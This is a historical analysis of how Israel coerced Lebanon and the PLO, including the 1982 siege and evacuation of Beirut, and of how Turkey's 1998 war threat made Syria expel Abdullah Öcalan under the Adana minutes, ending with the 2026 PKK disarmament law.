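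In March 1978 Israel invaded southern Lebanon as far as the Litani River. The invasion killed up to 2,000 people and drove out about 220,000, a third of the area's population. Many Lebanese blamed the PLO. On 27 April, nine years after the Cairo Agreement, the 74 members of parliament present voted unanimously to prohibit any armed presence except the state's own, officially adopting a goal that Israel shared.

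The government could not carry out the vote. Brynen describes two failed attempts to send soldiers south. In April 1978 a detachment went to take over the barracks at Nabatiyeh, but it broke up after the Lebanese Arab Army harassed it. That summer a full battalion advanced toward the border, but it also broke up after the militia of Saad Haddad, a Lebanese officer whom Israel backed, shelled it and blocked the road. Israel held Lebanon responsible for the south even though Haddad's militia was keeping the Lebanese army out.

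President Elias Sarkis then asked other Arab governments for help. At a summit in Tunis in November 1979, they reportedly noted a PLO promise not to attack from Lebanon but upheld the PLO's right to an armed presence there under the Cairo Agreement. King Hussein of Jordan could ignore the views of other Arab governments in 1970 because his army obeyed him. Sarkis had no comparable army, and punishing Lebanon further could not provide him with one.

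### The ceasefire of 1981

In July 1981 Israel bombed PLO offices in a crowded district of Beirut, killing between 90 and 175 people, most of them civilians. The PLO fired more than 1,200 shells and rockets into northern Israel over ten days. The bombardment killed six people and caused thousands to leave the northern towns, and the Israeli army could not stop it. The American envoy Philip Habib arranged a ceasefire on 24 July. Saudi and UN officials dealt with the PLO because Israel refused to negotiate with it even indirectly.

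Arafat enforced the ceasefire. Fatah threatened to use force against any Palestinian group that broke it, and confiscated artillery ammunition from two that had rejected it. The border stayed quiet for about nine months, which Israel had failed to achieve by pressing Lebanon. Direct threats seldom deter armed groups, but by 1981 the PLO had offices, hospitals and heavy guns to lose, and enough control over the smaller groups to keep an agreement.

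Israel's defense minister, Ariel Sharon, did not want this bargain to last, because it gave the PLO international standing and left it secure in Lebanon. He believed that destroying the PLO's base there would weaken its hold on the Palestinians of the West Bank and Gaza, and he hoped to install Bashir Gemayel, the commander of the main Christian militia, as Lebanon's president. On 3 June 1982 gunmen shot and badly wounded the Israeli ambassador in London. The Israeli government learned almost immediately that they worked for Abu Nidal, an enemy of Arafat, and that the PLO's own London representative was on their list of targets. Israel bombed Beirut anyway, the PLO fired rockets in response, and Israel invaded on 6 June.

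### Whom Israel was coercing

Israeli forces overran the south and surrounded West Beirut within about a week. Destroying the bases in the south was brute force in Schelling's sense. Taking a city full of fighters and civilians would have meant far heavier losses, so Israel shelled and bombed West Beirut, restricted its supplies and demanded that the PLO leave.

The siege was compellence, but Israel directed it at the PLO. The Lebanese government could not have expelled the PLO, and Israel did not expect it to. The siege therefore does not fit Pearlman and Atzili's definition of triadic coercion, though the raids of the previous thirteen years do.

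The PLO nevertheless depended on the residents of West Beirut and their political leaders as hosts, and they suffered most from the siege. Prime Minister Shafik Wazzan told Habib at the end of June that 600,000 people were still in West Beirut. *Sunday, August 8, 1982* (1982), part of a day-by-day chronology by the Institute for Palestine Studies, reports that residents got their first running water in two weeks that day, apparently because of American pressure on Israel. An estimated 130,000 refugees were living in lobbies, basements and underground garages.

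### The bargaining, June to August 1982

Sarkis formed a National Salvation Committee of the main Lebanese leaders in June. It soon split, according to the memoirs of Abdel Halim Khaddam, then Syria's foreign minister. Wazzan, the Shia leader Nabih Berri and Kamal Jumblatt's son Walid supported a continued Palestinian presence. Others, including Foreign Minister Fouad Boutros, wanted Habib to negotiate a solution. Sarkis thought the Palestinians could stay if they gave up armed action and accepted Lebanese authority, with American guarantees.

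Habib would not meet the PLO, so he negotiated through the Lebanese. The cables in the U.S. State Department's *Lebanese Crisis* (1982) show how little room this left Wazzan to negotiate. On 28 June Wazzan passed on proposals that included a symbolic PLO force in Lebanon. The next evening Habib read him nine points from Washington that ruled out any PLO military presence. Wazzan asked whether they differed at all from Israel's position, and complained that Habib had taken his ideas and buried them. Habib kept reminding him of the Israeli army around the city and warned of heavy fighting if the PLO stalled.

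On 30 June Habib returned with concessions. A token PLO force could gather outside the cities under Lebanese army control until all foreign forces left the country. The two sides had discussed a maximum of 500 to 1,000 men for it. An international force could come in from the start, and some fighters could disarm and stay as civilians, but the PLO's leaders had to leave. Wazzan accepted the token force because he did not want the Arab world to accuse Lebanon of chasing out all of the PLO. By then he was bargaining mostly over how the departure would look, which mattered to a Sunni prime minister who would have to face the consequences.

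Meanwhile, the Sunni politicians and notables of West Beirut, some of the PLO's oldest defenders in Lebanon, had begun asking it to leave. According to Khalidi, the PLO decided in June to leave and accepted Habib's plan in July. Negotiations in the remaining weeks were largely about where the fighters would go and who would protect the people they left behind.

Finding countries to take the PLO's fighters was difficult, and Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to President Reagan about the problem in a July memo, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Habib Meetings Regarding Lebanon War Ceasefire* (1982). Arab governments that praised the PLO in public had watched it fight the armies of two of its hosts. JTA's *Habib to Visit Israel, Arab Countries to Explore Ways to Solve Crisis* reported a Saudi and Syrian suggestion to move the fighters temporarily to northern Lebanon, which would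 have relieved Beirut but left the PLO's sanctuary in Lebanon. American officials feared that Israel would storm Beirut and that the world would blame the United States for the bloodshed.

The solution was to divide the fighters among eight countries: Jordan, Iraq, Tunisia, Syria, Sudan, Algeria, and North and South Yemen. Each government was more willing to accept a share because none had to take the whole force. Dispersal also suited Israel, since the scattered fighters could not easily act together.

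Arafat cared a good deal about how his men left. Habib first offered an overland exit to Syria in Red Cross uniforms, according to Al Majalla's *Arafat's 1982 exile from Beirut*. Arafat refused and insisted that his men leave openly, in military dress and carrying light arms. The final plan allowed each man a pistol, rifle or submachine gun. The PLO would hand over its heavy weapons to the Lebanese army as "gifts." Israel gave up almost nothing under these terms, and Arafat could present the departure as honorable.

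Palquest's *Departure Plan* (1982) reproduces the agreement of 20 August. All PLO leaders, offices and fighters in Beirut would leave within two weeks. Israeli troops would clear the road whenever a convoy passed through their lines. American, French and Italian soldiers would help the Lebanese army supervise the departure for up to thirty days. If the fighters fell behind schedule, the foreign troops would withdraw immediately. The United States sent about 800 men at the formal request of the Lebanese government.

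The first fighters sailed on 21 August. By 1 September, 8,144 guerrillas and 2,651 soldiers of the Palestine Liberation Army had left Beirut, along with 3,603 Syrian troops. Nobody seriously interfered with the evacuation.

### Why the PLO agreed

Rashid Khalidi, a historian who lived through the siege and later used the PLO's archives, concludes in *Under Siege* that direct military pressure had the least influence on the PLO's decisions. The defenders saw that Israel was losing soldiers and foreign sympathy because of their resistance, which hardened their resolve. According to Yezid Sayigh's review for MERIP, *Khalidi, Under Siege* (1986), two political disappointments persuaded the leadership that holding out was futile.

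Arab governments ranged from indifferent to hostile toward the PLO. The PLO, Egypt and France tried to get the United States to recognize Palestinian rights in principle in exchange for the PLO's evacuation from Beirut. Khalidi found that Syrian and Saudi mediators blocked the attempt. The PLO therefore left with no political reward.

The PLO had also lost Lebanese support. Its relations with the Shia of the south were bad before the war, the Druze had refused to allow PLO bases in their mountains, and clashes in Sidon had turned many of the city's Sunnis against it. Khalidi believes the PLO could have held out far longer with firmer Lebanese backing, even without Arab help.

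He is probably right that bombing the fighters did not break them. But it is hard to separate military from political pressure as neatly as he does, because the siege led Beirut's Sunni leaders to ask for a withdrawal. Brynen names years of Israeli attacks as perhaps the main reason the PLO lost support among the Lebanese, although he also blames the fighters' arrogance, their interference in Lebanese politics and their payments to street gangs to act as local allies. Israeli attacks did eventually turn many Lebanese against the PLO, but this took more than a decade and left the country in ruins, and Israel still had to send in its army to expel the PLO.

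### A guarantee without anyone to enforce it

The PLO had asked for protection for the Palestinian civilians who would stay in Beirut, many of them families of the departing fighters. Lebanon and the United States gave written guarantees, but these rested on promises from the forces the civilians feared most. Lebanon relied on assurances from armed groups, and the United States on assurances from Israel and the leaders of "certain Lebanese groups." The plan set a penalty for delays by the fighters but none for attacks on the civilians. The guarantees would be tested only after the PLO had given up its heavy weapons and left.

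The American troops withdrew on 11 September, ten days ahead of schedule, and the French and Italians had to follow. The U.S. State Department's documentary volume that should cover the decision, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XVIII, Part 2, Lebanon*, is still awaiting clearance. Days after the Americans left, a bomb killed Bashir Gemayel, whom parliament had just elected president. The Israeli army entered West Beirut, although Israel had pledged not to, and asked Gemayel's militia to search the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps for fighters.

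The militiamen killed people in the camps for more than two days. Brynen puts the dead at over a thousand men, women and children, while the Israeli commission of inquiry thought the number was probably 700 to 800. Brynen found that there were no guerrillas in the camps, only a small number of residents with some militia training. The Israeli government condemned the killings and denied direct responsibility, but the commission later found it indirectly responsible. The multinational force returned after the massacre.

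The promise of safe passage held. Foreign troops stood at the port during the evacuation, the departures were easy to observe, and Israel wanted the fighters gone. These conditions did not protect the civilians who remained after the ships sailed. Any armed group later offered similar terms had reason to doubt that its people would be safe if it complied.

### Tripoli and Tunis

The evacuation covered only Beirut. Thousands of Palestinian fighters remained in Syrian-controlled parts of the Bekaa valley and the north, and in October Habib was still calling for them to leave, as JTA's *Habib* (1982) reported.

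In an agreement of 17 May 1983, the Lebanese government gave Israel the promise it had always wanted from Lebanon, to prevent any armed band, base or office hostile to Israel on Lebanese soil. Israel would withdraw if the Syrians and the PLO did too, but neither had taken part in the talks and both refused. Gemayel's brother Amin, who had become president in his place, had been willing to sign, but his government could not keep the promise. It controlled little beyond the capital and soon lost West Beirut as well. In March 1984 it canceled the agreement.

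Syria, not the Lebanese government, forced Arafat out of Lebanon a second time. In May 1983 Fatah officers in the Bekaa rebelled, partly because Arafat had promoted two commanders who had fled their posts during the invasion. Syria supported the rebels and deported Arafat in June. His loyal units retreated to two refugee camps near the northern city of Tripoli, where he secretly joined them in September. The rebels, with Syrian and some Libyan help, took both camps in November and shelled the city, while Lebanese politicians urged him to leave.

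Saudi Arabia mediated a ceasefire on 25 November. On 20 December about 4,000 of Arafat's men left for North Yemen, Algeria and Tunisia on Greek ships, under the UN flag and with a French naval escort. The evacuation repeated most of the previous year's arrangements, with an outside mediator, several receiving countries and a protected sea route. However, Syria had wanted to control the PLO, and by leaving, Arafat kept his part of the organisation out of Syrian control.

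The PLO's leadership settled in Tunis, more than 2,000 kilometers from Israel. The organization had lost its last largely independent base next to Israel and could no longer shell Israeli towns. Its fighters were scattered, and its leaders had less control over them. In this narrow sense the invasion succeeded where punishing Lebanon had failed, but it did not achieve Sharon's political aim. Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza gave the rebels almost no support and continued to regard Arafat as their leader.

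Brynen puts the toll of the whole invasion at about 19,000 Lebanese and Palestinian dead, more than half of them civilians, and 30,000 wounded. The PLO lost perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 fighters. A count by the Beirut newspaper al-Nahar in September 1982 placed about 5,500 of the deaths in the Beirut area, the closest figure to an estimate for the siege alone. Israel's army fought on in southern Lebanon until 1985 and then kept a strip along the border. Hezbollah, a Shia movement that Iran supported, emerged in opposition to the occupation. The invasion removed the threat from the PLO with great loss of life and helped to produce a new one from Hezbollah, whereas a ceasefire in 1981 had given Israel nine months of quiet.

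Lebanon's parliament declared the Cairo Agreement void in May 1987, "as if it had never existed." L'Orient Today's *Palestinian armed presence in Lebanon* (2025) reported that the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, was in Beirut in May 2025 to discuss disarming the camps.

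## Turkey, Syria and Öcalan in 1998

On 8 October 1998 Syria expelled Abdullah Öcalan, after sheltering him and his Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) for well over a decade. Turkey had been threatening war for only a few weeks. On 20 October, in the Turkish city of Adana, a Syrian general signed a promise to end support for the PKK, and the danger of war passed.

Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, was a much stronger host than the Lebanese governments that had failed to control the PLO. His army also controlled Lebanon's Bekaa valley, where the PKK had its main training camp. He could probably have expelled Öcalan at any time. But Syria had promised to curb the PKK in 1987, 1992 and 1993, and each time it let the promise lapse. Any account of the expulsion has to explain why a demand that had failed three times succeeded in 1998.

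### What Syria gained from the PKK

The PKK went to war with Turkey in August 1984, demanding sometimes independence and sometimes autonomy for the Kurds of the southeast. By November 1997 the Turkish government estimated that more than 35,000 people had died. Accounts differ on when Öcalan settled in Syria. Roberts (1999), in *Turkey Looking Southeast*, puts it in the early 1980s, after Turkey's military coup, while Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan's high-profile exit from Syria* gives 1985. Daniel Pipes, in the Middle East Forum's *Hafiz al-Asad Should Be Careful*, traces Öcalan's ties to Syria to 1979, when he asked Palestinians there for aid and training. The PKK fought Israeli forces in Lebanon in 1982 and received a large camp in the Bekaa as a reward.

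Syria used the PKK mainly to press Turkey over water. In the early 1980s Turkey began a program of dams on the Euphrates and the Tigris to generate electricity and eventually irrigate about 1.7 million hectares. The Euphrates flows on into Syria and Iraq. Turkey promised to let through 500 cubic meters a second, which Roberts puts at about half the river's historic flow at the border, but Syria wanted a guarantee of 700. In December 1988 Turkey captured eleven PKK members as they crossed from Syria, and Pipes reports circumstantial evidence that they had intended to attack the Atatürk Dam.

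The two countries also disputed territory. In 1939 France, which then ruled Syria, handed Turkey the district of Alexandretta, now the Turkish province of Hatay. No Syrian government accepted the transfer. Syria rarely pressed the claim in public, but the weather map on Syrian television still showed Hatay as part of Syria in the 1990s. A newer grievance was Turkey's friendship with Israel, which from 1996 included military training. Most of the Syrian army faced Israel in the south, so Assad had reason to fear an Israeli partner on his northern border.

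Alan Makovsky and Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute, an American research organization, identified two other ways Syria used the PKK. In 1995 Syria directed a PKK invasion of northern Iraq to disrupt a peace agreement among Iraqi Kurds. The PKK also recruited Syrian Kurds, who might otherwise have turned their nationalism against Assad.

Syria saw Öcalan as a bargaining chip rather than an ally, according to Al Majalla. It hoped to use him to get Turkey to share the Euphrates and stop backing the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement that Assad saw as a threat. Turkey made such a concession only once, in 1987, when it promised Syria water. After that it insisted on keeping water and the PKK separate, because it expected that any reward for sponsoring the PKK would encourage Syria to use the group again over Hatay.

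### Three earlier promises

Until 1987 Syria denied that Öcalan was in the country. According to Pipes, it admitted his presence to Turkey only after the Turks showed that they knew his address in Damascus. That July Turkey's prime minister, Turgut Özal, visited Damascus, and each government promised to obstruct groups working against the other. Syria then moved Öcalan to new residences and moved most of the PKK's facilities to Syria from Lebanon, where Turkey might have attacked them. In October 1989 Özal publicly threatened to cut off water to Syria. PKK attacks declined briefly.

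In April 1992 the Turkish interior minister took four files of evidence to Damascus. Syria signed a second protocol, which Turkey understood to mean that Syria would declare the PKK a terrorist organization and arrest its members. The bases appeared to shut down, and Süleyman Demirel, by then prime minister, said that the PKK's headquarters in Syria no longer existed. By late July there were reports that Öcalan was back in the Bekaa and the main camp was operating. Makovsky and Eisenstadt mention aerial photographs showing that the PKK had moved a supposedly closed camp to another part of the valley.

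Syria made its third promise in November 1993, when a Syrian general signed an agreement in Ankara and assured the Turks that Syria would hand over Öcalan if it caught him. A Syrian minister announced on Turkish television that his country had banned the PKK. Two months later, Turkey's interior minister publicly disputed Syria's claim that Öcalan had left.

These failures had less to do with secrecy than with how little Syria lost by cheating. Turkey usually discovered the cheating within months. With rare exceptions, though, it kept the water flowing at the promised rate whether or not Syria restrained the PKK, so the water gave Syria little reason to comply. Turkey also complained and threatened repeatedly without acting, so p1, the chance of punishment if Syria refused, must have looked small to Syria's leaders. Makovsky and Eisenstadt add that Turkey had long lacked confidence that it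 could punish Syria militarily.

In January 1996 Turkey sent Syria a formal warning that it reserved the right of self-defense. That July Khaddam, by then Syria's vice president, persuaded Öcalan to agree to leave, but Öcalan stayed. The Syrians did not insist, because a settlement through Turkey's new prime minister, Necmettin Erbakan, briefly seemed close.

### Why Turkey threatened war in 1998

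No single attack set off the crisis, and relations had improved for much of 1998. They worsened late in the summer, when Prime Minister Mesut Yılmaz visited Jordan and Israel and the Syrian press protested. Makovsky and Eisenstadt, writing during the crisis, thought it arose from years of frustration and Turkey's growing sense of military superiority. The new military leadership that took over in August may also have wanted to prove itself. The PKK and the Kurdish cause were gaining recognition in Europe, which gave Turkey a reason to act quickly.

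The United States had set a precedent on 20 August, when it bombed targets in Sudan and Afghanistan and declared that terrorists would have no safe havens. A Turkish journalist close to the government quickly pointed out that Turkey could apply the same reasoning to Syria, and others in the Turkish press took up the idea.

Turkey also had less to lose from Arab anger than before. In a later analysis for the Washington Institute, Makovsky reports that the Arab world took 45 percent of Turkey's exports in 1982 and only 11 percent in 1997.

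### From the first threats to Öcalan's departure

Turkish newspapers carried a warning to Syria in mid-September. Late that month the chief of staff, General Hüseyin Kıvrıkoğlu, accused Syria of waging "undeclared war" through terrorism. Makovsky observes that Turkey had occasionally threatened Syria before, but never so insistently and explicitly in such a short time.

The fullest account of the Syrian side comes from Khaddam's papers. He took them to Paris in 2005, shortly before he broke with the government of Assad's son Bashar, and Al Majalla published them along with the official minutes of his last meeting with Öcalan. On 1 October Khaddam was with Assad in the coastal city of Latakia when they received a statement by Demirel, now Turkey's president. Khaddam understood it as a threat of military action unless Syria extradited Öcalan. He proposed an Arab and international campaign against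 the pressure. Assad wanted to avoid any hasty step that would look like giving in.

Over the next few days Syria issued a statement calling for dialogue and summoned the Turkish ambassador to receive a copy. The ambassador replied that Syria should hand Öcalan over "or kick him out of Syria and Turkey will take it from there." Expulsion, the alternative he offered, was a much easier demand for Syria to meet than extradition. He also told the Syrians not to claim that Öcalan was elsewhere, and listed European politicians who had met Öcalan in Damascus that summer, with dates. The most recent, a delegation of Italian communists, had seen him on 13 and 14 September.

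Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, flew to Damascus on 4 October to mediate. He and Assad agreed that he would tell the Turks that a war would unite the Arabs behind Syria, that Syria had nothing to do with the PKK, and that Turkey should drop its threats before serious talks began. American and British diplomats gave Syria their own warnings on 5 and 6 October.

At 8 p.m. on 5 October, Foreign Minister Farouk al-Sharaa came to Khaddam's home. Khaddam thought they should ask Öcalan to leave. He later wrote that Syria might risk war for its own central causes, but that doing so for Öcalan "made no sense." General Adnan Badr al-Hassan, the head of Syria's Political Security Directorate, arranged a secret meeting in his office for the next day. Khaddam knew that Assad preferred him to deliver the news.

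Mubarak returned from Ankara on 6 October and reported that the Turks were adamant, but that Demirel had said Syria must take some step that would let Turkey's army stand down. Demirel suggested an official statement condemning terrorism and the PKK. Assad refused, but agreed that al-Sharaa would go to Cairo and, when asked about the PKK at a press conference, say that Syria was willing to discuss Turkey's security concerns.

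Khaddam met Öcalan at six that evening. According to Khaddam, Öcalan looked frightened, rushed forward and tried to kiss his hand. They agreed that Israel and the United States were behind the Turkish threats and that the real aim was to bring down the Syrian government. Khaddam described the PKK as Turkey's pretext and asked how they could remove that pretext. Öcalan said he was willing to leave but hesitated because of concerns about his security. He suggested Cyprus, Greece or Iraq, and Khaddam suggested Armenia. When Öcalan asked for Syrian diplomatic help, Khaddam said the government could not give it because it kept announcing that he wasn't in Syria.

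Öcalan also pointed out that he had been observing a ceasefire since 1 September. Khaddam answered that Turkey had only become keener on war since then. Öcalan said that arranging his journey might take some time. Al-Hassan told him there was no time, since they did not know whether an attack would come that day or the next.

On 7 October Demirel said that Turkey was losing patience, and Yılmaz accused Syria of waging an indirect war. Turkish warplanes entered Syrian airspace during the crisis, according to Roberts. According to Al Majalla, Öcalan left for Greece on 8 October, although many other accounts give 9 October.

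### The missing army

Most accounts say that Turkey moved 10,000 troops to the Syrian border. Phillips (2011), in *Turkey's global strategy*, states this as fact. Makovsky calls the reinforcement widely reported but never confirmed. Roberts accepts the figure and argues that this was militarily a "phoney crisis," since such a small force suggests that the Turkish command did not expect to fight.

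In the minutes of Khaddam's meeting, Öcalan also speaks of 10,000 Turkish soldiers, but he places them in northern Iraq, where Turkey regularly sent troops, and says they were searching for PKK fighters near the Syrian border. The press may have taken the figure from that operation and applied it to the Syrian border, or there may have been two forces of similar size. Either way, the Syrians had seen enough to believe that a Turkish attack was possible.

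### The talks at Adana

After Öcalan left, Mubarak telephoned Demirel to explain Syria's position, and Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, took the details to Ankara. Al Majalla gives two dates for his visit, "Monday, 11 October" and 12 October. The 11th was a Sunday, so the 12th is more likely. Iran's foreign minister, Kamal Kharrazi, also carried messages between Turkey and Syria. On 13 October the Turkish ambassador told the Syrians that the coming talks would be secret and deal only with security, and that Turkey would disregard any attempt to add other subjects.

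The delegations met in Adana on 19 October. When the Syrians came in, only the foreign ministry's representative stood up on the Turkish side. The talks were more courteous the next day, when the Turkish diplomat Uğur Ziyal and General al-Hassan signed the minutes. According to Makovsky, al-Hassan had also signed the 1993 promise.

The Turkish Foreign Ministry's *We will carefully monitor the implementation by Syria of their commitments* (1998) contains the minutes and their second annex, the list of demands that Turkey had given Mubarak. Makovsky, who believed that Turkey had not released the annex, guessed correctly that it included a request for extradition.

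| Turkey's demand in annex 2 | What Syria granted in the minutes |
|---|---|
| Extradite Öcalan and his collaborators | Not granted; Syria said he was not in the country and that it would not let him back in |
| Prosecute PKK members | Syria said it had arrested many and sent them to court, and gave Turkey lists of names |
| Renounce its earlier stand and formally accept its obligations | Written commitments, with no admission of past support |
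| Allow no camps, weapons, supplies, money or propaganda | Granted |
| Stop giving PKK members false identity papers | Not mentioned |
| Stop helping fighters to reach Turkey and northern Iraq | A ban on entry from abroad, on transit to third countries and on activity against Turkey |
| Cooperate against terrorism | A telephone line and special representatives; a wider monitoring system left undecided |
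| Stop inciting Arab League members against Turkey | Not mentioned |

Turkey also reserved the right to use force in self-defense and to demand compensation for deaths and damage, but the minutes do not provide for compensation. Under the annex, Syria was to close camps in all territories under its control, which would include Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, but in the minutes the two sides agreed only to take up the matter with Lebanon, if Lebanon consented.

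Apart from a reference to reciprocity, nearly all the obligations fell on Syria. It received nothing on water, Hatay or Turkey's ties to Israel.

The Syrian text, from Khaddam's papers, is slightly more favorable to Syria than the Turkish one. In the Turkish text Syria has "recognized that the PKK is a terrorist organization," while in the Syrian text it will designate the PKK an outlawed organization, although a later clause calls Öcalan a terrorist leader. The Turkish text also says that PKK camps are no longer operational, which implies that they once were, whereas the Syrian text says only that the PKK may not establish any. Both English versions are translations, so the exact wording matters less than the overall pattern that Syria comes closer to an admission in the Turkish text.

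### How Turkey could check

The minutes set up a direct telephone line between senior security officials. Each country would appoint two special representatives to its diplomatic mission in the other. Turkey also proposed a system for monitoring the security measures and their effectiveness, but the Syrians agreed only to refer this to Damascus and reply as soon as possible. No clause gave Turkish inspectors a right to visit a suspected camp or set a penalty for violations.

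Öcalan's expulsion, the most important part of the bargain, needed little monitoring because he was famous and wanted publicity. Within weeks he had turned up in Rome. It was harder to check whether Syria was still letting money and weapons through, and Turkey relied on its own intelligence, reportedly with help from Israeli satellites, and on the threat it had just made. Foreign Minister İsmail Cem said after the talks that Turkey would watch carefully whether Syria kept its commitments.

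### Why Assad gave way

The most common explanation for why Syria gave in is that Turkey was militarily stronger. Turkey had between 175 and 200 F-16 fighters, while Syria had about 40 modern combat aircraft and had not fought in the air since Israel shot down 86 of its planes in 1982. Syria's ground forces were half the size of Turkey's, and most of them were in Lebanon or on the Golan Heights, facing Israel. Makovsky notes that Syria never reinforced its lightly policed northern border. Israel tried to stay out of the crisis and slightly lowered its military profile on the Syrian border, but Assad would still have had to worry about the south if he moved his army north.

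Khaddam's papers support this explanation. He told Öcalan that Syria had no troops on the Turkish border, that strikes on its oil installations would paralyze the country and that people would go hungry if Turkey hit the wheat farms. He wanted Öcalan to leave, so he had a motive to exaggerate, but his account of the previous evening with al-Sharaa shows the same fear of risking the country. Roberts may well be right that 10,000 troops were too few for a ground war, but the threat did not depend on those troops, because Turkey could have bombed Syria without invading.

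Syria's military weakness does not fully explain why it gave in, because weak states often defy strong ones. During the crisis, Makovsky and Eisenstadt thought Assad might see advantages in being attacked, since it would win him Arab support and embarrass Turkey over its ties to Israel. They doubted that he would keep to Turkey's terms for long.

They seem to have overestimated the PKK's value to him. Öcalan was useful for harassing Turkey, but Syria's main conflict was with Israel, and Khaddam was unwilling to weaken that front for somebody else's cause. Acting against the PKK was also fairly safe, because it had only a few hundred fighters in Syria, if later reports of expulsions are a guide, and no army or political party in Damascus took its side. In the inequality, V was moderate and A was low, so Syria's refusals before 1998 had depended on the left side being close to zero. Once Turkey's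 threat became credible, the left side rose sharply and Syria complied.

Syria's isolation after the Cold War left it without protection and made the threat more believable. The Soviet Union had supplied it with advanced weapons on easy terms, and no other power took its place. The United States listed Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism, and after the August bombings a government that sheltered an armed group could expect little sympathy. American officials told Turkey to "cool it," but their statements moved toward the Turkish position as the crisis went on. Iran mediated and did not threaten Turkey. However, Syria had already lost its Soviet patron when it made and broke the promises of 1992 and 1993, and Assad did not face a serious threat until 1998.

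Mubarak's mediation let Assad comply without admitting much. Syria had always denied hosting Öcalan, so it could let him leave quietly and then truthfully say he was not there. Al-Sharaa answered a reporter's question instead of issuing a formal condemnation, and Syria made its promises to Egypt almost as much as to Turkey. Turkey weakened this arrangement by publishing the minutes, which reportedly dismayed the Syrians, but Öcalan had already left.

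The order of events suggests that saving face affected how Assad gave way more than whether he did. Khaddam says he and al-Sharaa had decided by the evening of 5 October that Öcalan should leave, before Mubarak came back with Demirel's terms. Mubarak may still have influenced the decision on his first visit, by convincing Assad that the Turks were serious.

He also carried something close to an assurance. Demirel had explained what would allow his army to stand down, and Turkey confined the talks to the PKK, so Assad had some reason to think that more demands would not follow at once. Khaddam did not trust this, and believed that Turkey wanted to overthrow the Syrian government whatever Syria did about Öcalan. A host that believes this would normally have no reason to comply, but Khaddam argued that expelling Öcalan would take away Turkey's excuse and bring Arab and foreign governments onto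 Syria's side. Compliance could therefore lower p2 even if Turkey's intentions were as bad as he feared, because an attack would then do Turkey more harm.

Turkey never had to carry out its threat, so Syria's security services remained intact and could do what Turkey wanted.

### From Damascus to Nairobi

Öcalan spent the next four months looking for a country that would let him stay. In Al Majalla's account, Greece was about to arrest him when his organization got him to Russia. Russia's parliament wanted to give him asylum, but the government, under American pressure, made him leave after two weeks. Makovsky instead writes that he went to Moscow from Damascus, and mentions rumors that he traveled through Tehran.

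Öcalan next went to Rome and asked for political asylum. Italy arrested him, expecting to extradite him to Germany, where he faced old charges. But Germany had large Turkish and Kurdish communities and did not want the trial, so it never requested his extradition. For a time the result looked bad for Turkey. In an unscientific poll on a newspaper's website, two-thirds of respondents thought Turkey had been better off with Öcalan waging war from Syria than making propaganda in the West.

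Italy considered trying Öcalan itself, but he left in January 1999. He reached Kenya with Greek involvement, and in February Turkish intelligence seized him in Nairobi and flew him to Turkey. A court sentenced him that summer, and he has been in prison ever since. Syria had refused to extradite him, but expelling him was enough because other governments also came under pressure and none would shelter him for long.

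Öcalan's fighters found another sanctuary more easily than he did. According to press reports after the Adana talks, Syria had expelled 300 to 400 of them to northern Iraq, where the PKK already had bases. Turkey later had much less success getting the Kurdish authorities there to remove them.

### Whether Syria kept its promise

A month after the signing, Turkish officials were reportedly unhappy with how slowly Syria was carrying out its commitments, especially on monitoring. Makovsky doubted that the change would last. He pointed out that the document was labeled "minutes" rather than an agreement, that Syria had not released the Arabic text, and that it had made almost all of these promises before. Each time, Syria had reduced its support for the PKK for a while and then resumed it. He expected Assad to do the same again when Turkey was distracted.

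The first formal review went better than this forecast. Turkish and Syrian security officials met in Damascus on 23 February 1999, days after Öcalan's capture. The Turks asked whether the PKK had hidden American Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the northeastern city of Qamishli, and whether another Kurdish group had a camp near Latakia. They also raised the names and activities of some PKK members. Al-Hassan denied there were any missiles and said Syria was hunting the group as outlaws. According to Al Majalla, both sides said they were satisfied. The evidence for this comes largely from Syrian records, but Turkey did not renew its threats. At the end of March a Syrian deputy prime minister went to Turkey to discuss trade, and neither side raised the issue of water.

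Relations stayed good for about twelve years. *A constructivist international relations approach to Turkey-Syria relations during 1998-2011*, a thesis from Marmara University, calls the period a golden era. Until 1998 no Syrian head of state had visited Ankara, and within a decade the two governments were working closely together.

Fear of Turkey's army probably explains Syria's first months of compliance better than it explains the later years. With Öcalan in a Turkish prison, Syria could no longer bring him back, and the PKK was worth less to it. Syria also had trade with Turkey to lose if it resumed its support. Another Marmara thesis, *A turning point in turkish-syrian relations*, adds that the two countries increasingly saw the same threats after 2003, when the balance of power in the region shifted. In the inequality, the crisis raised the cost of refusing, and better relations then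 lowered the value of the group. Makovsky could not have foreseen this in 1998, and his caution was reasonable given the earlier record.

The arrangement set out in the Adana minutes collapsed after the Syrian uprising of 2011. Turkey backed opposition groups that were fighting Bashar al-Assad, and his government supported the PKK's Syrian wing. The minutes had depended on reciprocity, which neither side now offered. Assad had little to gain by honoring Syria's promise, since Turkey was already helping his enemies and would probably have continued anyway. The United States later backed an alliance of Syrian forces that included the PKK's Syrian wing, and Russia proposed building on the minutes so that Turkish and Syrian security services could cooperate against it.

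### The PKK's dissolution

In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband, after Öcalan called for this from prison. On 10 August 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a law on the return of PKK members, by 468 votes to 88. Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reported that lower-ranking members who took no part in killings or other serious crimes may return from northern Iraq under certain conditions. The law excludes Öcalan and the senior leadership.

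The fighters have to disarm before they get any of this. Security agencies must first establish that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and has surrendered all its weapons, and Turkey's National Security Council must confirm the finding. The state will then defer investigations and prosecutions for five or ten years, depending on the offense, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). Members will have six months to apply, according to Michigan Public's *Turkey's parliament approves a pardon-like bill for thousands of PKK militants* (2026). The PKK therefore has to trust the Turkish state when the group is least able to defend itself, much as the PLO had to trust its guarantors in Beirut. The Jerusalem Post's *PKK warns Turkey disarmament process could stall without political reforms* reported that Cemil Bayık, a senior PKK leader,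 objected that the law does not clearly connect giving up weapons with a move into democratic politics, and warned that disarmament could stall.

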